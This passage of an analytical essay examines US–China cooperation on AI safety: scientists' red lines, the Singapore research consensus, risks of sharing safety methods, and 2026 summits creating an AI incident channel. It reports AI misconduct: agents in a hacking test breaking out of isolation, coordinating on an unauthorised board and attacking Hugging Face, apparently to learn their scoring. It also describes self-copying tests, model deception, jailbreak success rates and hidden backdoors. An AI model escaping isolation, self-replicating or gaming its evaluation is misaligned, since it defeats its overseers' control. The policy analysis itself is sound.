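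The clearest evidence of influence comes from outside government. A World Economic Forum (2025) article on red lines for AI names the Beijing statement. Shanghai AI Lab's safety framework, written with Concordia AI, uses red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication and deception. Researchers have used it to evaluate 18 leading models. The Venice signatories, two of whom worked at the lab, had already proposed combining the Beijing red lines with early-warning thresholds. The statements could plausibly have led to these evaluations, although Concordia also compares the framework to those of AI developers elsewhere.

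Singer and colleagues describe a slower kind of influence. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng all helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Signing international statements had helped make AI safety a respectable policy topic in China. Even so, Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. At its launch, the association had no apparent role in testing Chinese models.

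In July 2026, Xi spoke of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubts that he meant misalignment as safety researchers understand it. The scientists may have helped bring the idea to his attention. Showing that they did would require an early draft, or an official willing to explain where the words came from.

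### Doubts about the signatories

The people at these meetings do not represent AI scientists in general. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing dialogue, found "remarkable agreement" about red lines. Such agreement would be unsurprising if the organisers mostly invited people who were already worried. The commentator who wrote about the Geneva talks for Geopolitechs thought most Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI.

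Concern extends beyond the signatories, however. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese engineer who is not on the lists for the first four dialogues, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, according to Concordia AI, he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. The proposals can also be sensible even if few scientists support them. The statements are good evidence that prominent experts in both countries can agree on details, but not of what most of their colleagues think.

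It is harder to tell whether Chinese participants can speak freely. Singer and colleagues note that the heads of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials, who keep research priorities in line with national ones. The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention censorship or American export controls, on which the participants would probably have disagreed along national lines.

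But Yao has been at least as blunt at home as abroad. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". In London he and Zhang endorsed a passage saying that delays are particularly important for powerful open-weight models, which can't be recalled once they are released for anyone to download. Beijing promotes open-source AI, and five months later its UN ambassador proposed it as a remedy for American dominance. Their signatures on that passage suggest that Chinese scientists have some room to disagree with official policy. Their government ties also make them more useful, since officials who trust them may listen to their criticism.

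The statements are not binding, even on the companies whose executives signed them. Defenders of the dialogues can point to Cold War precedent. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons. The Beijing signatories credited scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert nuclear war. On this view, the scientists' job is to prepare workable proposals for when governments want them.

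Participants have had good access to Chinese leaders. On the second day of the Beijing dialogue they met senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" but did not commit themselves to anything by doing so, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, during the Shanghai dialogue. The official summary does not specify which dangers they discussed. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues mention no comparable meeting with senior American officials. That is a serious gap, because by 2025 Washington was at least as hard to persuade as Beijing.

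### What would be left to discuss

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement that went further than any of the dialogues. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Yao and Zhang signed, as did Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Solving alignment would do much to meet the scientific condition, but the public might still withhold support, for example because people feared for their jobs or distrusted the technology's owners.

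The dialogues would lose much of their original subject. The Beijing lines on replication, power-seeking and deception would prevent little unless an operator ordered an AI to cross them. The lines on weapons and cyberattacks would matter as much as before, and so would nearly everything in the London statement. The meetings would need more biologists and security engineers and fewer specialists in AI deception of developers.

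In Venice, the scientists wanted states to be able to verify that powerful systems were safe. If every AI obeyed its operator, a state would instead mainly want to verify how capable its rival's systems were and what the rival planned to do with them. Governments guard that information much more closely than their methods for keeping AI obedient.

The Ditchley signatories partly anticipated this in 2023, when they wrote that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". They offered no specific remedy for that danger, and the Beijing, Venice and London statements do not address it.

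In London the scientists limited their warning about misuse to "non-state actors", which left out what the American and Chinese governments might do to each other with obedient AI. The definition of the term differs slightly between the two languages. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities", while the official Chinese translation refers to actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权的行为者). A private company that a government hires to hack its rival could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

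## Joint safety research between rivals and the Singapore Consensus

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, who all took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also sat on the committee that drafted a research agenda for a meeting in Singapore on April 26, 2025. The agenda became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The dialogues mostly advised governments and companies on rules, while the scientists in Singapore discussed which technical problems to work on and which results competitors could share without harming their own interests.

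### Who met in Singapore and what they agreed

More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. American contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, from the research organisation RAND, and from universities such as MIT and Berkeley. Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI.

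No Chinese technology company appears on the 2025 list. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined the second meeting, in May 2026, as did two from CAICT, a state think tank. Neither list includes an American federal official, although Britain, Japan and South Korea sent people from their AI safety institutes to both meetings.

The contributors grouped the research into three areas:

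- **Assessing risk.** Researchers would develop tests for dangerous abilities, and ways for outside auditors to examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Building trustworthy systems.** This covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- **Keeping control after deployment.** This includes monitoring, off-switches and methods for supervising AI that may actively resist supervision. One proposal is to have weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, and to estimate how often that would work.

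The Singapore Consensus notes that much current research treats alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Success in the second and third areas would therefore produce controllable AI, which a government could also use against its rivals.

The Singapore Consensus bases its case for sharing research on "areas of mutual interest", meaning results that a developer would want its competitors to have out of self-interest. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. Similarly, a country that discovered a new model could help criminals anywhere might warn other countries so that they could protect themselves.

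The comparison works well for accidents and crime, but less well for two countries that might go to war. Boeing may lose sales if Airbus makes a safer aircraft, but it doesn't have to worry that Airbus will use the aircraft as a weapon against it.

The second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which adds a fourth area, on helping society withstand the failures and misuse that prevention misses. Its contributors, from 13 countries, also argued more boldly for sharing, writing that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", though elsewhere they made an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The claim is plausible for incident reports but much harder to believe for methods that make AI obey.

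### Which research rivals could share

Both versions of the consensus cite a more cautious paper on this question, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). It begins with four reasons rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before. Some dangers are too large for one country to manage, such as criminals laundering money through cryptocurrency. A leading country may give away a safety device because it wants its enemy to have it, as the United States did in the 1960s with basic designs for locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. Rivals may want to reduce the chance of an unwelcome surprise, which was the purpose of the unarmed surveillance flights under the Open Skies Treaty. They may also want to share a large cost, as with the International Space Station.

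Fear of losing control of AI fits the first two reasons. The other two would remain even if alignment were solved, because rivals would still want to avoid surprises and save money.

Bucknall and colleagues then describe four risks. Joint safety research might advance AI's dangerous abilities everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might expose secrets, for instance if researchers had to study a country's power grid to estimate how well AI could attack it. It could also give a hostile partner an opportunity for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

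| Area | Example | Main worry | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Good |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government shapes the standard to favour its own companies | Good |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build harmful AI | Harder |
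| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The rival learns how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues rated verification and protocols as lower-risk areas for cooperation because verification often only confirms what the other side has already been told, and protocols write down what both sides already know. This also limits protocols, which can spread good practice but can't solve a problem that nobody has solved yet. Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of cooperation, leaving its specific benefits for later work, and stressed that rivals should not necessarily avoid the harder areas.

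RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly favors topics such as risk management and incident reporting over technical research. It adds that Americans might learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

### What Americans and Chinese have done together

University researchers already cooperate a good deal. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese scientists have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

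The governments have done much less. American and British government institutes tested an OpenAI model together in 2024, but Washington and Beijing do not appear to have announced any joint test. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), written in July, still treated sharing tests for dangerous abilities as a topic for future talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames bureaucracy as well as mistrust, since neither government has an institution that combines skill in testing models with authority over national security and access to top leaders.

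Most testing so far has happened in parallel. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones and use some of the same methods. The lab's 2025 study of 18 models found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several, according to a Foreign Affairs article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026).

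The same article describes American government tests of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard tricks for getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from the model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. The testers did not need Beijing's cooperation, because anyone can download the model. Chinese testers can't examine the leading American models as closely, because their developers keep the weights secret.

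The clearest joint products are documents. The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue updated their glossary in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that such modest work survives political trouble because it is useful to both countries at home. The 2026 Singapore meeting also produced a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

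In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explored how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into claims each could check. Its Chinese and Western co-authors include Lu Chuanying, a participant in the Brookings dialogue.

These documents fall almost entirely within verification and protocols, the areas that Bucknall and colleagues favoured. This only weakly supports their ranking, because some of the same people were involved in the work. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann co-wrote both papers and contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, and Mindermann was a lead writer of the second.

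Testing a competitor's models is difficult even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

### Sharing a test for self-copying

The scientists in Beijing had made copying itself without approval one of their red lines for a model. To test for this, an American laboratory might put a model in a sealed network and give it an imitation cloud service, a little money and access to its own weights. In the first run, the testers give the model unrelated work and watch whether it rents a server and starts a second copy. In the second, they tell it to copy itself, to find out whether it can.

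If the laboratory shared this test with a Chinese counterpart, the Chinese researchers would learn how to build the sealed network, which steps the Americans considered important, and what score they found alarming. They would not need to learn how American models work or how well they had scored. Bucknall and colleagues think software for running tests is generally safer to share than the tests themselves.

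The Chinese side could misuse the second run. Someone who wanted a self-spreading cyberweapon could train a model on it repeatedly until the score improved. The techniques for getting a model to do its best are more sensitive, because they can also improve its performance outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite the prompt "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and is now built into some developers' products. Sabotage would be a small risk if the Americans only handed over files, but a larger one if each side tested the other's models directly.

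Both countries would gain from sharing. The Chinese laboratory might catch a dangerous model before it escaped and spread, possibly to American networks. Sheehan probably has this sort of exchange in mind when he suggests that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is worth giving even to an adversary.

The Foreign Affairs article sensibly proposes sharing how to run a test but not the specific tactics for making a model misbehave. But a tester without the best tactics may conclude that a model can't copy itself when it can, so the version of a test that is safest to share is also the most likely to give false reassurance.

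If alignment were solved, no model would copy itself against its operator's wishes, so the first run would do little to help prevent loss of control. The second would still interest anyone building a self-spreading weapon or defending against one, so the test would be as open to misuse as before.

### Sharing a method that makes AI obey

Now suppose the American laboratory finds a training method that makes AI follow its operator's instructions much more reliably. If it shares the method, Chinese models become less likely to escape, but also more useful to the Chinese army. A commander might refuse to launch a thousand drones if one in fifty ignored an order to turn back, but agree if the figure were one in a million.

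RAND describes a milder version of this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. Developers can use the technique to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. RAND also compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, since they might encourage China to move faster with AI. More controllable AI would be more likely to be used in weapons, possibly while still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

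Sheehan's rule is little help here, because obedience counts as both safety and capability. The method might lead an army to use a model it had not been using, even without raising the model's score on any test of skill.

Narrower methods may be easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of AI copying or improving itself without approval, provided they lower global risk and reveal nothing sensitive. A safeguard that only blocked self-copying would help an army much less than a general method for making AI obey. It would also do less to prevent loss of control, since an AI can deceive its operators without copying itself.

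### Sharing the method or keeping it

As joint research made AI easier to control, each government would worry less about AI escaping and more about its rival having AI that reliably obeys. This would gradually weaken the reason for working together, and researchers would face pressure to stop sharing just as their work began to succeed. Governments can foresee this, so they may tell their scientists to withhold their best results from the start.

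The choice would be hardest if one country solved the problem first. Suppose the United States did. American AI would do what its operators intend, but Chinese AI might still escape and spread abroad, so Washington would have a selfish reason to share the method. Sharing it would also give Beijing weapons it can trust. Withholding it might let Washington turn its lead into a decisive advantage, but China might rush out unsafe systems for fear of falling behind.

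RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers would soon make most of the same discoveries anyway. It replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress sped up. However, if China were going to find the method by the summer, the United States would lose less by sharing it in the spring, but sharing it would also prevent only a few months of danger.

Sheehan warns that America's lead in safety research is far from guaranteed, and China might solve alignment first. American officials would then have to decide whether to trust a Chinese method that might contain a backdoor. They could test it, but a backdoor designed by the people who understood alignment best might be very hard to find.

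The best time for the United States and China to agree to share a general method for making AI obey may be before either has found one, when each has reason to fear that the other will find it first. Both could promise to publish any such method, or to exchange it for limits on military use that inspectors could check. A promise to publish would be very difficult to enforce, because a laboratory that found the method could say nothing and an inspector would not know what to look for.

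## The 2026 summits and the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but didn't hold a second round for more than two years, even as scientists were working out which safety research rivals could share. In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Over those months, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about AI incidents.

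### Hacking fears and the May summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later found from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. China had an extra reason to worry, because an American company was choosing which organisations could protect themselves first.

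Most of this alarm was about misuse. Banks that feared Mythos worried about what thieves or hostile governments might tell it to do, and a more obedient model would have been more useful to those attackers.

American officials were also concerned about a different danger, accidental conflict between the two countries. According to Fudan University, before Trump left for Beijing they hoped to use the visit to open a formal channel on AI that would help avoid such conflicts. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit and that there was nothing specific to announce.

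Trump was in Beijing from May 13 to 15. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leading AI powers needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the sake of human civilisation, but he did not name any danger.

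Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more enthusiastic, listing the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to the aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The term "protocols" could mean anything from a procedure for testing models to an agreed telephone number, so it did not reveal much about the subject of the talks either.

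The presidents agreed to talk in May, after the hacking scare but two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the fear of losing control of AI vivid. That fear may already have influenced them in May, but the timing suggests that concern about misuse did more to restart the talks.

### New York and the September announcements

The talks took four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described a planned meeting on the risks of frontier models and tensions caused by the AI race. By early September, two sources had told Reuters that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

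Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit. The meeting seems to have covered more than AI, because the Xinhua report carried by China Daily placed the exchanges within wider consultations on trade and the economy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry nevertheless announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. The ministry apparently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

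Putting economic officials in charge was a significant change from the Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials had led. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the Geneva talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier treated climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Bessent and He, who had spent much of 2026 bargaining over tariffs, had more authority to make a deal than the Geneva delegates but probably knew less about how to test a model for deception.

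In New York, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents related to national security. The officials also discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent and He had thus prepared most of what the presidents announced a few days later.

The White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue late on September 25, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit. The fact sheet also included a communication channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The Chinese list of outcomes, published by Xinhua, uses the term "AI" instead and places the item seventh of eight.

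Both governments dropped the phrase "national security" from Bessent's proposal. The change might have widened the channel to cover incidents such as a hospital's AI system giving patients the wrong drugs, or it might only have spared the negotiators an argument about whose national security counted.

The American term makes the agreement sound more ambitious than it was. Four days after the announcement, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). An "SI incident" therefore need not involve an AI far more capable than people, and might involve only a malfunctioning customer service program.

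The presidents dealt with military crises separately from the AI dialogue. According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported that work on military communications would speed up. If one country's AI-guided drone strayed into the other's airspace, officials would first have to decide whether to use the AI dialogue or the military channel.

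### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both governments had promised another exchange in the autumn, but it is not clear that a formal session took place. By early December, neither appears to have announced one or published an agenda or a list of participants.

Bessent seems to have expected the summit to serve at least part of this purpose. On November 10 he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

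Trump and Xi met on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists He Lifeng among those present, and Bessent had also travelled to Shenzhen. The two officials who had led the New York talks were therefore in the same city that day, and their governments may have counted that as the promised exchange. The governments may instead have held a session without publicising it, or missed the date.

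The summit produced very little in writing about AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua attributed this statement to Xi alone and did not say that Trump agreed. It also reported a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but did not say whether the plan would cover AI.

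In the Chinese-language report, Trump also calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), a remark that the English version leaves out. The White House had said in September that both sides would adopt the new term. Xinhua was polite to Trump without committing China to anything, using his preferred term for his remarks and the ordinary Chinese word for AI (人工智能) for Xi's.

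American officials described more than either text contains. Trump said, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called these "minimum", while other reports called them "joint". Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he did not define it. The next day, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI.

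Neither man announced that the two countries had exchanged methods for testing models, although Bessent had named this as an aim nine days earlier. They also did not say whether the incident channel was working. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion to announce progress on either.

### "Always under human control" and "exactly where it is"

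On the morning of September 24, before his summit with Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". Roytburg noted that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words the day before.

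A government could easily accept both statements, although they sound opposed, because Trump was refusing new rules and Xi was naming a goal without proposing any rule for reaching it. China had also resisted calls that month to slow AI development, so Trump had some basis for claiming to speak for Beijing. He was wrong only if Xi meant that present arrangements were inadequate, which Xi did not say.

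The Department of Justice would be poorly suited to guarding against loss of control. Prosecutors can punish a company after its AI has done damage, and fear of prosecution might make other companies more careful. But they cannot stop an AI that has copied itself onto servers abroad, and they have no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou. Trump's own Treasury secretary had evidently seen the need for something more, since he had already proposed the incident channel in New York.

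The two countries' roles had changed since Geneva. In 2024, according to Americans who recalled the talks, their delegation stressed the danger of runaway AI and the Chinese officials set it aside. In 2026, President Xi spoke publicly of human control, while the American president preferred not to intervene. This does not prove that Beijing had become more worried than Washington. Human control had been part of official Chinese language since at least 2021, and Xi could repeat the phrase without conceding anything. Roytburg points out that it also allowed Beijing to appear as the responsible party.

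On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, as he had at the UN, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But Trump also spoke that day of guardrails agreed with China. He seems to have been willing to make a limited arrangement with the one country he regarded as a serious competitor.

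### Why the two governments said they were talking

The officials and their texts gave several reasons for the talks, and these depend on unsolved alignment to very different degrees.

| Reason | Evidence from 2026 | Would it remain if alignment were solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Xi's calls for AI to stay under human control | Mostly not |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | The hacking scare; plans for early warning of threats | Yes |
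| Misunderstanding between states | American hopes of avoiding accidental conflict | Yes |
| Bargaining over trade and chips | Talks led by economic officials; Xi's wish for looser chip controls | Yes, and probably more strongly |

Bessent's language in November is hard to place in one row. Keeping human judgment "firmly in command" could mean preventing an AI from deceiving its operators, or keeping tired officials from approving whatever a machine recommends. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He probably meant the two countries' political systems, and an obedient AI would do little to prevent that kind of misunderstanding.

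Trade and chips explain the attendance and timing of the talks better than their purpose. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests for September. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not on the White House's first list of business leaders travelling to Beijing, but he boarded the presidential plane when it stopped in Alaska to refuel. Fudan University reports that this drew considerable attention from people watching for signs of a chip deal. Asia Times reports that Washington also wanted to discuss a commercial issue, the protection of intellectual property.

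But neither government needed an incident channel to sell chips or buy soybeans. The channel is the most specific thing they agreed on, and it would be useful in responding to an escaped AI, a criminal or a false alarm. They may have been able to agree on it because they did not have to decide which of these dangers worried them most. For the same reason, their agreement is only modest evidence that they share a fear of losing control.

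The Chinese government's aims are the hardest to establish. Shortly after the September summit, it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), again putting development first. Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing research centre, complained that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed talks and had therefore left Americans to choose many of the proposed topics.

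### How an alert might work

Neither government has publicly said which incidents would be serious enough to report or, as Berkowitz noted, what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it would be of limited value until both sides know when to use it.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a good case for working out what the channel would need. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

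After an American company's AI attacked Hugging Face, its head, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open model from a Chinese company instead.

If the agents had broken into a similar platform in China, OpenAI would first have had to notice. It could then have given the platform the technical facts directly, probably faster than any diplomat could. It would also have told the American government, which would have alerted Beijing. The governments have not said which offices would send and receive these messages. Bessent negotiated the channel with a vice premier, but few officials would want to disturb someone that senior over a stolen password. Technical staff would have to handle most alerts and know when to involve senior officials.

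The American government would also have to decide how much to reveal.

| What Beijing would want to know | What Washington could send | What Washington might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attack still going on? | When it began and when the company shut the agents down | How long the company took to notice |
| How did the agents get in? | The network addresses and passwords they used | Any unknown software flaw that American spies might want to use |
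| What did they take? | A list of copied files and a promise to delete them | Anything of value to American companies |
| Who is responsible? | The company's name and a statement that nobody ordered the attack | Full records of the test, which would show what the model can do |

Chinese engineers could check much of this against their own records, without needing to trust anyone. If Washington gave them the addresses the agents had used, they could search the records for those addresses and fix the vulnerability.

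Beijing would find it harder to believe the statement that nobody ordered the attack. That statement is also the main thing a government channel adds, since the company could have sent the rest by itself. Beijing would know that American intelligence agencies hack foreign computers, and that "the AI did it" would be a convenient excuse. The agents came from a hacking test, so OpenAI had deliberately told them to attack something. Seven hundred of them working together would look like an organised campaign. The choice of target would also raise suspicion, because a rival might want to search a platform full of Chinese models. The White House had accused Chinese entities that spring of stealing American AI, and officials in Beijing might conclude that Washington was doing the same in return.

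The true explanation would not help much, because a Chinese official would have to tell his superiors that several hundred American programs had broken into a Chinese company to find out their marks.

Washington could make its account more credible by sending the alert before the Chinese platform noticed the attack, because a spy agency would be unlikely to reveal its own operation and explain how to stop it. An alert that arrived after Chinese engineers had traced the attack to California would be much less persuasive. Sending it early enough would depend on a private company promptly admitting something embarrassing.

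Outside investigators could also help, but even a quick investigation is slow for a crisis. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack the month after it happened. METR is also American, so Beijing might insist on sending its own experts, and OpenAI and the American government would be reluctant to let them read the records of a secret model's hacking test. Qi Haotian's proposal from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would avoid some of this difficulty by having the two sides first check whether an anomaly is spreading and leave blame for later.

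The July attack might make a later alert easier to believe. The victim was a New York company, which American intelligence had no obvious reason to attack with several hundred AI agents. Chinese officials who followed the case would know that an American model had done something like this at least once without anyone telling it to. Tsinghua CISS cited the incident as a reason communication between the two countries had become more vital.

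If the agents were Chinese and the victim an American bank, Beijing would have the same trouble being believed. It would also have to admit to its main rival that a Chinese company had lost control of its AI, which would be awkward after Xi's promise that AI would always be under human control. And many leading Chinese models are open and can be downloaded and run anywhere, so the developer might never learn that its model was involved and so have nothing to report.

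In July, Washington could truthfully say that an AI had acted against its operator's wishes. If alignment were solved, no government could plausibly say this. An American agent that broke into a Chinese platform would be doing what someone had asked it to do. The break-in could still be an accident, for example if a tester had typed the wrong address, but Beijing would have stronger grounds to suspect a deliberate attack.

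The two governments could still use alerts about misuse. If OpenAI found a criminal gang using one of its models to attack hospitals in Chengdu, it could close the gang's accounts, and Washington could tell Beijing which hospitals were at risk and how the gang was getting in. Chinese officials might suspect that the gang worked for the American government, but they could protect the hospitals anyway, because those details would be useful whoever was behind the attack.

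### What the sceptics suspect

Sceptics in each country think the other came to the talks for something besides safety. American critics can point to Geneva, where the Chinese delegation turned quickly to export controls, and to Xi's requests about chips in 2026. On this view, Beijing will discuss AI's dangers as long as it hopes to get hardware in return, and it might also hope that a safety dialogue will persuade Washington to delay its most advanced models while Chinese companies catch up.

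According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected the administration to tighten controls on Chinese AI despite the talks. Bessent had made the reverse claim to an American audience in June, saying that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead.

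There is also some reason to think Washington wants information. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, openly recommended talks partly to get it. An alert from Beijing might reveal which Chinese laboratory had built an unusually capable agent and how badly the laboratory had secured it. American companies already publish a good deal about their own incidents, so Beijing might well disclose more through a private channel than it learned.

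The suspicion about chips is partly right, but the events of November count against its strongest version, that chips were Xi's only reason for talking. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) also described fresh curbs as a threat to the truce between the two countries, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved after the summit. Xi nevertheless called again for closer coordination on AI safety, which he might have been expected to withhold if he only wanted chips. He may still have been keeping the subject open for a later bargain, and a sentence in a readout is an easy way to do that.

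The suspicion about delay is weaker, because nothing the two governments announced in 2026 would slow anyone down. They did not agree to cap the size of models or postpone their release, and Trump said he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing could later try to use the dialogue to slow AI development, but Washington could refuse.

The worry about information can be addressed, at least for the incident channel, because a sender can warn its rival about an attack without describing the model that carried it out. The victim would probably discover some of the facts anyway. Exchanging methods for testing models is riskier, as Bucknall and colleagues had warned. That may be one reason the governments announced the channel in September but had still not announced any exchange of testing methods after Shenzhen.

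The dialogue could survive mixed motives. Beijing can want both chips and a warning when an American model escapes, and an official who hopes to learn a rival's secrets can still respond to an alert. The dialogue would be in danger if either government made one aim a condition for the other. If China stopped sending alerts whenever Washington tightened its export controls, the channel would be least reliable when relations were worst. Brookings lists three questions among those the two governments still have to settle: how the dialogue relates to chip controls, who should take part, and how to deal with open models.

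The first real alert from either government would be better evidence of its motives than another summit. The sender would be admitting a failure to a rival that might use it for propaganda, and would be unlikely to win any concession on chips. If a government sent an alert promptly when relations were bad, it would be hard to accuse it of talking only for show.

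## Nuclear arms control as a record of cooperation over controllable weapons

A nuclear missile can malfunction or be fired without authorization, but it has no aims of its own and cannot deceive its operators. The American and Soviet leaders who negotiated over these weapons mainly feared each other. Their agreements are therefore the nearest thing in history to a test of what rivals would still agree on if AI alignment were solved.

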